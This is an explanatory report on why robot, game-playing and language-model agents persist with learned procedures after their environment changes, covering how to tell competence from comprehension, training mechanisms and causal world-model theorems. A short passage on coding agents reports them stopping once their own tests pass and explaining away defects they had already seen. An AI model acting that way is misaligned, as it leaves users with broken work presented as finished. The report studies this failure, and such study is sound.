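# Why learned procedures fail when environments change, and how to tell competence from comprehension in AI agents

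## What a scripted procedure is, and what competence and comprehension mean

A robot arm that has learned to put a bottle of salad dressing into a basket may keep closing its gripper where the bottle used to stand, even after the bottle has been removed. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports this behavior in simulation. The arm ran on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Models of this type complete over 90% of the original tasks, in which every object stands almost exactly where it stood in training. Game-playing programs and software agents show versions of the same weakness. They do well at first, but when something their success depended on changes, they carry on as before.

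Engineers want to know in advance whether an agent will still succeed if its environment changes. It is also unclear what anyone can conclude from a good score, because an agent may be good at a task without comprehending it. Everyday language is too imprecise to distinguish the two.

### Agents, policies and loops

An agent is a system that acts in an environment over a series of steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, in which an agent must also observe the effects of its actions and use that feedback to adapt. The first, broader definition is more useful here because it is unclear whether the robot arm uses feedback.

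An agent's policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that maps what the agent has observed to its next action. A robot with instruction *l* and observation *oₜ* at time *t* samples its action *aₜ* from the probability distribution π(*aₜ* | *oₜ*, *l*). The environment then changes state, the camera records *oₜ₊₁*, and the cycle repeats. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt (*o₀*, *a₀*, *o₁*, *a₁*, …).

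The same scheme covers a language-model agent, which is a large language model that calls tools in a loop and uses their results. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes how software around the model carries out each tool call and puts the result into the next prompt. Each call to the model still only predicts the next piece of text, but the whole system can work as a controller.

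A heating boiler on a timer runs open loop, burning from six to eight whatever the temperature in the house. A thermostat closes the loop, because new temperature readings determine whether the boiler burns. Most modern robot policies fall between the two. They predict a run of future actions from one set of camera images, then carry out part of that run before taking new images into account. As *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) explains, the length of the run is usually called the *prediction horizon*, and the length of the part that the robot carries out is called the *execution horizon*. The robot acts open loop until the execution horizon ends.

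Open-loop action can work surprisingly well. *DexArena* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands, restored each demonstration's recorded starting state in simulation and replayed the recorded actions without feedback. Of 4,112 replays, 3,222 (78%) succeeded. The rate was 98% for opening and closing things and 65% for insertion and assembly, probably because small deviations matter more when parts stay in contact. *Interaction Latents as Actions for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) also reports that success varied by task. Replay without feedback flipped an egg in every trial but succeeded only 40–50% of the time at peeling, cutting and wiping. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (2025) describes MT3, a system that estimates where an object is and then replays a demonstrated movement on it. The paper reports that MT3 handles a wide variety of tasks but cannot detect an error once a movement has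 begun.

So a high score is weak evidence that an agent uses feedback. A closed loop is also weak evidence, because a policy can receive new observations without changing its actions. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, then tested six vision-language-action models. All six received camera images of the new arrangement, but five still closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had stood in training.

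### A test for scripted procedures

An agent's wiring isn't enough to tell whether a procedure is scripted, so the definition has to be based on behaviour. A scripted procedure is a sequence of actions that continues unchanged when an outcome it depends on has changed. The test is to change an outcome that the right action depends on, while keeping the task solvable, and see whether the agent's actions change. Rigidity is the degree to which they stay the same.

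Each condition excludes a misleading result. Repainting the wall calls for no new action, so an agent is right to carry on as before. Moving a cup by a centimetre may not call for one either, if the old grasp is wide enough to catch it. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) calls this incidental robustness, where the robot replays a learned motion that happens to succeed in the new setting. The task must also remain solvable. If the bottle is gone, no grasp can succeed, and nothing in the task rewards the arm for stopping. Moving the bottle is a better test, because an agent that responds to the change can still succeed.

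Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, turned this reasoning into a procedure for software agents. They start from a successful trajectory and look for an assumption it depends on, such as that the agent can write files to a certain directory. They then break that assumption without changing the instruction or the grading, and keep the altered task only if the old solution fails and a revised one works. They measure the adaptation gap, which is the success rate in the original environment minus the success rate in the changed one, in percentage points. An agent that succeeds only 20% of the time in the original environment cannot lose more than 20 points, however rigid it is. The gap is also an imperfect measure of rigidity because rigidity concerns an agent's actions rather than its success. An agent that notices the change, tries six new approaches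 and fails at all of them has a large gap but little rigidity.

A procedure is scripted with respect to a particular outcome, so the same policy can respond to one change but not to another. When Zhang and colleagues left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object, the model π0 changed its movement but went to where that object had stood in training, so its movement depended on the instruction but not on the object's actual position. When Xu filled a simulated mug with coffee, raising its mass from 16.5 to 186.1 grams, the model π0.5 dropped it. Across a range of such objects, most models lifted the heavy version much as they lifted the light one. A procedure can also be scripted with respect to the result of the agent's own last action. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) point out in *PerturBot* that a gripper that has closed on nothing may lift anyway. In *AdaManip* (2025), a policy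 trained without examples of recovery kept repeating its door-opening motion on a locked safe instead of switching to the knob.

### Three robots and a cup

Imagine three robots that fetch a cup from a table in the next room. They usually go through the nearest door, but a second door further along the corridor leads to the same room.

Robot A replays the motor commands recorded on one successful trip. Robot B uses a trained network that links camera images to movements. When it sees a closed door ahead, it pushes the handle and rolls forward, and when it sees a cup, it steers towards the cup and grasps it. Robot C keeps a map of rooms and doors, corrects it when its camera or a failed movement shows that the map is wrong, and searches it for a route. In the original room, each robot succeeds on all 100 trips, and another thousand trips there would not distinguish them.

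| Robot | Original room | Cup at the other end of the table | Usual door locked, second door open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, replays recorded movements | succeeds | fails | fails |
| B, reacts by learned associations | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| C, plans with a map | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

Robot B fails at the door because a locked door looks just like an unlocked one, so its network keeps producing the same push. The robot's adaptation gap is 0 points for the moved cup and 100 points for the locked door.

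The results in the table depend on details of the story. If Robot B's training had included locked doors, Robot B might turn round and try the other door. If Robot C's map had been fixed at the factory, Robot C would drive to the empty end of the table. Results like these show which changes a robot handles, but they only suggest how it handles them.

A robot controller can score highly on a benchmark by looking up stored examples. In *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) built a controller with no trained policy. It stored about 137,000 moments from 1,693 demonstrations, each with the actions that came next. At every step, it found the stored moments most similar to the current one and averaged their actions, giving closer matches more weight. It succeeded on 91.7% of attempts at LIBERO, the standard set of simulated tasks that the bottle example comes from. The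 best of nine trained models reached 97.7%, and two of the nine scored well below the lookup controller.

The lookup also lost only 9.3 points, less than any trained model, when the tasks changed in ways such as camera angle, wording and object layout. A small drop under one family of changes therefore doesn't reveal how an agent works, because an agent that only blends old demonstrations can show the same result.

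### What can look like rigidity

Suppose Robot B leaves the locked door, reaches the second one and fails to get through because it never learned to turn a round knob. It lacks a skill, which we can check by placing it directly in front of the second door and asking it to open that door. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) applies the same idea to robots that pick one object out of several. It scores how well a robot carries out the pick separately from whether it chooses the right object, because a single success rate mixes the two.

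An agent also cannot respond to a change that is missing from its observations. In *LTM* (2026), a robot had to move a requested number of objects out of a box. A model without memory succeeded on 11.25% of attempts, and a version that retained the interaction history succeeded on 82.5%. The model without memory tended to keep picking until the number of objects left in the box was about the same as it had usually been in training. This behavior is scripted in a sense, but the model had no record of how many objects it had already moved. For software agents, Singh and colleagues control for missing information by stating the change in the instruction without advising the agent how to respond. If success recovers, the agent could cope with the change but had failed to find out about it.

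Information can also reach the network and be overridden there, which does count as rigidity. In π0.5, Zhang and colleagues found that the network's processing of the object's name shifted to the object's new position in the image, while the arm mostly went to the old one. By a strict count, the model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. When they blocked the direct route from the instruction to the action, leaving only the route through the image, the count rose to 64. The new location was already influencing the arm, but a learned link between instruction and place usually overrode it.

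An agent pursuing a different target from the intended one is harder to spot than one repeating a scripted movement, because it may pursue that target flexibly. If the cup in training was always red, a robot may have learned to fetch red things, and it would then skillfully follow a moving red sponge and ignore a blue cup. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes robot policies of this type. In training, a visual cue always matched the instruction. When the two disagreed, the policy carried out the task associated with the cue. Moving the suspected target distinguishes the two cases, because only an agent pursuing that target will follow it.

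Finally, persistence is sometimes right, and whether it counts as a fault depends on the information the agent had at the time. Doors stick, so it is sensible to push the handle a second time, though not a fiftieth. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines why robot policies often do better when they carry out long runs of actions without checking new observations. The paper's explanation is that human demonstrators act on more than the present view (someone stirring a pot keeps track of how long they have stirred), and a policy that receives only the last few images cannot recover that information. Committing to a long run of actions makes up for the missing history. When the researchers gave the policies a long enough history, the advantage disappeared and the most reactive policies did best.

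### Competence, robust competence and comprehension

In this report, competence means success at a stated rate on a stated set of tasks and conditions. A claim that Robot A is competent at fetching cups is therefore incomplete without the success rate and the conditions, as in "Robot A fetched the cup on 100 of 100 trips, with the cup in its usual place and the door unlocked."

Robust competence is competence that survives a stated family of changes. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) use the phrase to mean a stable, flexible and reliable ability to succeed across a variety of situations. That captures the idea but doesn't specify which situations, and an agent can be robust to some changes and not others. Robot B, for example, still succeeds when cups are moved but fails when it encounters a lock.

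Comprehension means having and using an internal model of how the parts of a domain depend on one another, so that the agent handles new changes correctly. Robot C comprehends the floor plan. Its map records that both doors lead to the same room, so it changes its route after one failed push. An agent can comprehend one domain but not another, and can comprehend a domain to different degrees. Robot C may comprehend nothing about cups, and lift a full one the same way it lifts an empty one.

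A world model is information inside an agent that predicts what the environment will do after each action, but researchers use the term in different ways. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish a weak sense from a strong one. In the weak sense, an agent has a world model if an observer can read the state of the world from the network's internal activity. In the strong sense, the model must also be coherent, influence what the agent does, and carry over to new situations. Comprehension requires a world model in the strong sense, because the agent must use the model as well as have it.

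An agent can be robustly competent without comprehension. If Robot B is trained in ten thousand buildings full of locked doors, it may match Robot C on every lock included in that training. The difference between them would then appear only if they met a kind of change the training did not include, such as a flooded corridor, or if someone inspected their internal workings.

Readers from linguistics or psychology will know "competence" in nearly the opposite sense. Following Noam Chomsky, those fields use "competence" for an underlying capacity and "performance" for how that capacity shows on one occasion under particular constraints. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because the question's wording confused her. Chomsky's terms would describe this as poor performance by a child who may still have the capacity. In the sense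 used here, her competence on that test was low, which doesn't settle whether she has the capacity. Both usages are legitimate, but "the agent lacks competence in the changed room" is a much stronger claim in Chomsky's sense than in this one.

None of these definitions implies that an agent experiences anything or holds beliefs. Lin distinguishes task competence from agency and recommends describing what a system can do in functional terms, without treating fluent output as a sign of beliefs or desires. In these terms, saying that Robot C has registered the locked door means that a failed push changed an entry on its map, and that this change made it go to the other door.

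## How training produces procedures that ignore their outcomes

Ordinary training can produce a robot that keeps pushing at a locked door. Training adjusts a policy until its actions score well in the training situations, and in many of those situations the score is the same whether or not the policy checks that an action worked. At least six mechanisms can produce a policy that doesn't check whether its actions worked. They overlap, and several may contribute to a single failure. The evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

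### A training loss constrains behaviour only where there is data

Most robot policies learn by imitation. Engineers record demonstrations, which pair each observation with the action a human operator took. They then adjust the network to reduce its *loss*, the average difference between its predicted actions and the operator's. Suppose one version of Robot B pushes the door and rolls forward, while another pushes, checks whether the door moved, and turns to the second door if it didn't. If every door in the demonstrations opened, both versions predict the same actions and have the same loss, so training doesn't favour the one that checks. If one door in a thousand stayed shut, the version that checks would have a lower loss on only a thousandth of the data.

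Researchers can test this argument cleanly with instructions, because they can remove them completely. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model trained on LIBERO with the instruction hidden throughout training. It succeeded in 92.3% of trials across three groups of tasks, compared with 96.2% for the same model trained with instructions. Hiding the instruction lowered success by at most 6.0 percentage points on any group. The model could succeed without instructions because the task was usually clear from the scene.

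Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, explain this with a short piece of information theory. Let *v* be the camera image, *ℓ* the instruction and *a* the action. The conditional mutual information *I*(*ℓ*; *a* | *v*) measures how strongly the action depends on the instruction once the image is known, and it has an upper limit:

*I*(*ℓ*; *a* | *v*) = *H*(*ℓ* | *v*) − *H*(*ℓ* | *a*, *v*) ≤ *H*(*ℓ* | *v*)

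Here *H*(*ℓ* | *v*) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If a scene with a bottle always comes with the instruction to pick up the bottle, both that uncertainty and the mutual information are zero. The inequality also holds if *ℓ* is replaced by any other input, including a signal that reports whether the last grasp succeeded. If every grasp in the demonstrations succeeds, that signal never varies, so a policy cannot learn to respond to it from those demonstrations.

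Lian and colleagues also ran a fourth group of LIBERO tasks, in which the same scene is paired with several tasks. The model trained without instructions succeeded 9.8% of the time on this group, compared with 97.4% for the model trained with instructions. So the same kind of network does learn to use the instruction when the data require it.

These experiments show which policies are compatible with the data, but not which one a normally trained model learns. To find that out, researchers have to remove the instruction at test time instead. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that blank instructions left the success rate of the model OpenVLA-OFT largely unchanged on tasks that vary the object. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), by contrast, π0 averaged only 26% success across LIBERO when every instruction became a generic command such as "do something". In *Where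 Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 97–100% of the time on the object tasks with unreadable instructions, while π0.5 fell to 62–72%. The paper attributes the difference to the training recipe. Even a large drop doesn't prove that a model uses the instruction, because a nonsense sentence may disrupt a policy simply by being unfamiliar. The mathematics still holds, but it doesn't predict which of the equally good policies training will produce.

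### In a deterministic environment, a fixed sequence can be optimal

If an environment always starts in the same state and responds to an action in the same way, the best policy produces the same actions on every attempt. An agent can memorize those actions, ignore its observations, and get the same score.

The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games that became a standard test for learning agents, had this property for years. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated the problem with an algorithm called the Brute. It stores every history of actions and screens it has encountered, follows the best one so far, and occasionally tries a random action in search of something better. The paper cites an earlier comparison in which the Brute beat the best learning method at the time on 45 of 55 games.

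They responded with *sticky actions*. At every time step, with probability 0.25, the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A memorised sequence that changes action 20 times would run exactly as planned on about 0.3% of attempts (0.75²⁰). The researchers compared the Brute with DQN, a neural network that chooses actions based on the screen image.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
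|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

Other researchers had tried starting each game from a random position, but the game was deterministic from there on, and methods like the Brute still did well. Sticky actions became common practice, and Google's research framework Dopamine (2018) turned them on by default.

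DQN's scores barely moved, so a deterministic environment allows an agent to memorise but doesn't force it to. Sticky actions also remove only the rigidity that depends on exact timing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) found that agents trained with the same 25% repetition still performed worse when the games were simplified. Those agents did respond to the screen, but they often relied on the wrong features of it.

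### A cue that accompanies the right action can take the place of its cause

In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Blüml and colleagues describe agents that learned to infer the ball's position from the opponent's paddle. A map of the pixels that influenced the network highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agents appeared to be playing sensibly. Their dependence on the opponent's paddle shows up only when someone hides the opponent or changes how it moves, and the agents start to miss the ball.

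Researchers call this *shortcut learning*, meaning reliance on a cue that works in training but not elsewhere. A related term in imitation learning is *causal confusion*, where a policy treats something that merely accompanied the demonstrator's action as the reason for it. Policies are especially likely to rely on the demonstrator's previous action. People mostly continue what they were doing a moment earlier, so a network that receives a few seconds of history can predict most actions by copying the last one. At a locked door, such a policy would keep pushing because it had just been pushing. Zeng and colleagues say causal confusion is why the vast majority of imitation-learning policies have no memory, or only the last one or two images.

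Varied data do not necessarily remove shortcuts. Lian and colleagues trained a model without instructions on two large collections of real robot demonstrations, recorded in many different scenes. Its loss fell to 0.13, compared with 0.08 for a model trained with instructions. In simulated scenes that looked different from training, it almost never succeeded, while the model trained with instructions succeeded about 55% of the time. Lian and colleagues suggest that the model without instructions relied on features such as lighting or background, but they infer this from the results without having isolated the features. The Pong case is better evidence because the cue is known and researchers could change it separately. The robot policies in *When Listening Becomes Easier* are also better evidence, since they followed a visual cue when it disagreed with the instruction.

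### Stored action values go stale

An agent may have learned from outcomes throughout its training and still act on old ones. Many agents that learn by reinforcement, from rewards instead of demonstrations, store an *action value* *Q*(*s*, *a*), an estimate of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, set out the standard rule for updating it after each step, known as Q-learning:

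*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *η* [*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward just received, and *s*′ is the next situation. The discount factor *γ* makes later rewards count for less, and the maximum picks out the best action available in *s*′. The bracketed term is the prediction error, and the learning rate *η* sets how much of it the agent corrects in each update.

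Suppose an agent at a junction has learned that going left is worth 10 and going right is worth 6. The trip ends after either turn, so only the immediate reward matters. The left reward then drops to 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, each trip to the left reduces the stored value of going left by a tenth, to 9, 8.1, 7.3, 6.6 and then 5.9. The value falls below 6 only after five unrewarded trips, so the agent turns right on the sixth.

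The delay can be much longer. If going right were worth only 1, the agent would waste 22 trips. If going right is worth 6 but the agent must take one extra step, with its own stored value, between the left turn and the reward, it wastes 14 trips (with no discounting). This is because the first trip without the reward lowers only the value of the last step, and the value of turning left starts to fall on the second trip. A network whose weights stay fixed after training in effect has a learning rate of zero, so it will go left indefinitely unless something it observes shows that the reward has gone.

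An agent with a *transition model* stores where each action leads and what reward it finds there, and computes values from these when it needs them. As soon as it records that the left reward is 0, it compares 0 with 6 and goes right. It switches this quickly only if it corrects its model quickly. If it adjusted its estimate of the left reward by only a tenth per trip, it would also waste five trips. The model's reliable advantage is that correcting one entry changes every value that depends on it, however many steps away. Carvalho and colleagues make the same point about a blocked route, which alters one part of a model but many stored values.

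In a halfway design, the *successor representation*, the agent stores how often it expects to visit each future situation, and it stores the rewards separately. It multiplies the two to get a value, so it adjusts at once when a reward changes. But if a corridor closes, its expectations about where it will end up are out of date, and it has to relearn them.

Engineers still store values because planning takes a lot of computation. One sweep of value iteration, a standard planning method, takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of situations. Planning also needs an accurate model, which is difficult to learn. The calculation showing that stored values go stale is certain for an agent that keeps a separate entry for each action, but less certain for large neural networks, where changing one value also shifts others. The outcome-devaluation experiment from psychology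 can test whether a trained agent behaves this way.

### Robots that move in batches cannot react until the batch ends

Most robot policies predict movements in batches, usually called *action chunks*, which add a delay of their own. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, gives typical figures. A batch of 50 actions at 50 per second takes 1,000 milliseconds to carry out, while π0 computes one in 50–70 milliseconds. If the robot carries out the whole batch before using a new image, a cup that moves just after the batch begins has no effect on the arm for almost a second. On a conveyor belt running at 5 centimetres per second, the cup would move about 5 centimetres in that time.

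Checking more often can make robots perform worse. Each batch is a separate prediction, and a new one may begin some distance from where the old one stopped, which makes the arm jerk. The robot may also switch between plans. Zeng and colleagues describe a simulated kitchen robot that approached a light switch, abruptly changed course towards a knob and collided with it. Another robot kept lining itself up with a table leg and never picked it up.

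Zeng and colleagues tested their explanation, that long runs of actions make up for a short memory, with a scripted demonstrator whose actions depended only on what the policy could also observe. Policies trained on its demonstrations did best when they used new images after every action. The researchers then gave the demonstrator hidden plans, pauses of hidden length and repeated attempts at alignment, and medium-length runs became best again. Designers keep policies' memories short because they fear causal confusion, and this makes open-loop movement useful.

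Several recent methods try to remove the delay while keeping the robot's movements smooth. *Real-time chunking* computes the next batch of actions while the current one is running and fits the new movements to the ones already under way. According to the review, reaction time is then limited by computation time rather than by the length of the batch. *REACT* (2026) keeps a rolling queue of actions, removing completed ones, adding rough new ones at the back, and refining those in between using the latest image. *πR²* (2026) points out that faster computation alone is not enough, using the method FASTER as an example. FASTER gets the first actions of a batch to the robot sooner but still bases the whole batch on a single observation, so the robot starts moving earlier without responding any better to what happens during the movement.

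Another approach is to vary how much of each batch the robot carries out. *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) notes that the balance between reacting and sticking to a plan shifts between phases of a task, such as carrying a part and inserting it. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) describes a method for estimating how much of each batch to carry out, using the model's attention weights, which show how strongly it draws on each part of its input. With this method, the robot carries out less of each batch during contact, such as when the gripper grasps a cube.

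*What Makes a VLA Reactive?* compares several remedies on π0.5, including in trials with a real robot picking cubes from a conveyor belt. With ten actions per run, policies that stopped to compute each batch succeeded in 20% of trials, while those that computed during the movement succeeded in 60–75%. The best method joined its batches into one continuous curve. A method that replanned whenever the model's uncertainty was high never beat the best fixed run length, because that uncertainty can be low just before the object moves away. One policy started each batch so slowly that, when it replanned early, it received almost the same image, predicted the same slow start and barely moved. Each real-robot setting had only 15–20 trials, so small differences between methods mean little.

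The delay within a batch is the best understood of the six mechanisms because it follows directly from how the controller works, but it also explains the least. A robot that returns to an empty spot in batch after batch has had a new image each time, so its persistence must have another cause.

### Language-model agents repeat themselves and expect software to behave normally

A language-model agent usually gets a new observation after every tool call, along with a growing record of its own earlier steps. Because a language model's basic training teaches it to continue text in the way it has gone so far, a record full of one kind of action can make that action more likely.

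Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, tested agents with different amounts of conversation history in eight environments, including mazes and web tasks. The small model Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 points with its full history, 64.9 with only the last six rounds, and 68.9 when the software periodically cleared most of the history. As the model wrote each word of a reply, it attended disproportionately to words at about the same position in its previous replies, as it would if it were copying them. This evidence is correlational, and removing history can also lower scores. In two of the eight environments, GPT-4o-mini scored about 8 and 10 points higher with its full history than with the last six rounds.

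Larger models seem less prone to repeating an action just because it appears often in their context. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested models on bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. A 2-billion-parameter model became more certain of an action the more often that action appeared in the context, even when its rewards were low. A 27-billion-parameter model mostly avoided this but settled too early on whichever option had the best rewards so far. Training on such problems can make early settling worse. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), trained models were more likely than the original model to abandon the best option for the rest of an attempt.

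*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of planting errors directly in a model's history. Models kept a running total, looking up one number in a supplied list at each turn and adding it. The researchers made a chosen share of the earlier answers wrong and scored only whether each new addition was correct, so an earlier mistake did not make later answers count as wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were no less susceptible, but models that reason in writing before they answer were not affected. Most current agents use such reasoning models, so this form of repetition is probably less of a problem than it was.

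Expectations about software have been more persistent. Singh and colleagues break some of a model's assumptions, which they attribute to what it has learned about how software environments normally behave. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) adds that a model's knowledge of tools is stored in fixed parameters, while the tools change or disappear.

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) documents these expectations on live websites. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, a list of the actions available on each page, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. Many of these involved a search box or similar element that websites often have but this one lacked. When the researchers deleted the valid action that the model had chosen, it invented one in 38% of cases and picked another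 listed action in the rest.

Much stronger models have a related weakness. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) examines coding agents that build on their own earlier work, using models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, and only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. In many failures, the agent had already seen evidence of the defect and either explained it away or stopped anyway. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that agents look up the information they expect to need but seldom change their strategy when they find something unexpected.

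## What theory says an agent must know to cope with change

Some agents adapt when someone locks a door or moves a cup, and researchers have long disagreed about whether they need an internal model of their environment to do so. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent that keeps sensing the world and reacting to it doesn't need an internal one. People on the other side have often cited the "good regulator theorem", which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970, as proof that every good controller contains a model of what it controls. The theorem establishes much less than that. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that its definition of a model includes even a policy that assigns the same action to every situation, such as always pushing.

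Two newer theorems are more precise. One covers agents that cope with changes to their environment, and the other covers agents that pursue many goals in a fixed environment. In both proofs, an observer offers the agent a graded series of choices and notes where the agent switches from one option to another.

### Coping with a changed environment

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

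A *causal model* consists of a diagram of which variables influence which, plus the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. It also predicts what happens when someone sets a variable directly, which a record of correlations does not. Suppose a building's fire alarm can lock a door. The building's records show that alarms and locked doors occur together. The causal model also represents the fact that setting off the alarm tends to lock the door, while locking the door by hand doesn't set off the alarm.

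A *distribution shift* is a change in how the environment produces the situations an agent meets. Richens and Everitt represent shifts as interventions on variables, such as fixing a variable at one value, adding a constant to it or flipping it. They also allow mixtures, where one intervention happens with probability *q* and another with probability 1 − *q*. *Regret* is the best possible policy's expected score minus that of the agent's policy, both measured after the shift.

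If an agent has zero regret under every such shift, its choices determine the causal model of everything that influences the score, including variables the agent never observes. This holds except in finely tuned environments where influences happen to cancel out. If the agent's regret is small, its choices determine an approximate model, which may miss the weakest causal links. The model's errors grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, anyone with an approximate causal model can work out policies with low regret.

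The proof shows how an observer could rebuild the model by questioning the agent. For example, suppose a robot must choose a door before it starts moving. The usual door scores 1 if it is unlocked and 0 if it is locked. The second door always scores 0.6, because the route is longer. The observer knows these scores and wants to find *p*, the probability that the usual door locks when someone sets off the alarm.

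If the robot is told that the alarm will go off, it chooses the second door, which shows only that *p* is at least 0.4. To narrow this down, the observer proposes a lottery in which someone sets off the alarm with probability *q* and otherwise props the usual door open. The usual door is now worth 1 − *qp* on average, so as *q* rises, an optimal robot keeps choosing it until *qp* reaches 0.4. If the robot switches to the second door at *q* = 0.5, *p* must be 0.8.

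The observer also needs *p*₀, the probability that the usual door is locked when someone keeps the alarm off. The robot chooses the usual door when told that the alarm will stay off, so this lottery needs an alternative that counts against that door. With probability *q*, someone keeps the alarm off, and otherwise someone locks the usual door. That door is now worth *q*(1 − *p*₀) on average, so an optimal robot chooses it only once this reaches 0.6. If the robot switches to it at *q* = 2/3, *p*₀ must be 0.1. Because *p*₀ differs from *p*, which is 0.8, the alarm must be one of the causes of the lock. The observer can then repeat the method for whatever sets off the alarm, and work backwards through the whole diagram. In the first lottery, a robot with regret of up to 0.05 may switch anywhere between *q* = 0.44 and *q* = 0.56, so the estimate of *p* could fall anywhere from 0.71 to 0.91.

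If training records show only that alarms and locked doors occur together, an engineer cannot determine which causes the other without further assumptions. No learning method can guarantee low regret under all the shifts if its training data leave the causal direction undetermined. The Pong agents that located the ball by watching the opponent's paddle had this problem.

The theorem assumes that the agent is told which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt chose this assumption deliberately. Adapting to an unknown change is harder than adapting to a known one, so it requires at least the same knowledge. That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't address how the agent notices the change, which is the difficulty when a locked door looks just like an unlocked one.

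Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study agents that have to find out which environment they are in. For example, a robot might work in two buildings with identical corridors, where the usual door is locked in only one building and a notice at the entrance says which. By the time the robot reaches the corridor, its camera shows the same view in both buildings, but the right action differs. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both buildings must have different memory contents in each at that point.

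They also give a lower limit on the difference. Suppose every good route passes through the corridor, delay barely lowers the agent's reward, and choosing the wrong door lowers it by ten times the agent's largest shortfall. The two distributions of memory contents must then differ by at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. A single stored bit could meet this requirement, so telling two environments apart takes far less than a model of either. To recover a model from memory, Yamin and colleagues need the stronger assumption that the agent can also use its memory to predict how well each action would serve a range of one-step test goals.

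The 2024 proof is also limited to decisions that leave the relevant parts of the environment unchanged, such as labelling an image. Most robot actions change them. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment, including agents that act over many steps with only partial information.

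### Pursuing many goals in an unchanging environment

Richens and colleagues consider an environment with a finite number of situations, in which the agent can get from any situation to any other and always sees which one it is in. *P* is the probability that a given action in a given situation leads to a given next situation. The environment is *stationary*, meaning that these probabilities never change. A world model is a table of estimates *P̂* of all of them.

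The agent receives goals made of sub-goals in sequence, such as "reach the door, then be on the other side of it one step later". A goal may also offer alternatives joined by "or". Its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. On every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's probability of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the highest probability that any agent could achieve, where *δ* is the failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed half the time, an agent with *δ* = 0.1 succeeds at least 45% of the time.

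For any such agent that chooses its actions without randomness, an observer can work out estimates from its choices alone, with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

The method relies on either-or goals. Suppose a stiff door opens on 80% of pushes. The observer asks the robot to push it ten times and get either at most *r* openings or more than *r*. The robot's first action commits it to one alternative. It can't influence how often the door opens, so it does best by choosing the likelier alternative. At *r* = 7, "at most 7" has a probability of 32%, so a good robot chooses "more than 7". At *r* = 8, "at most 8" has a probability of 62%, so the robot switches. The observer divides 8 by the ten pushes and estimates the door's probability of opening as 0.8.

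A less reliable robot makes the switching point less precise. With *δ* = 0.5, the robot could still back the less likely side at *r* = 8, since 38% is more than half of 62%. In that case it would switch at *r* = 9, and the observer would estimate 0.9.

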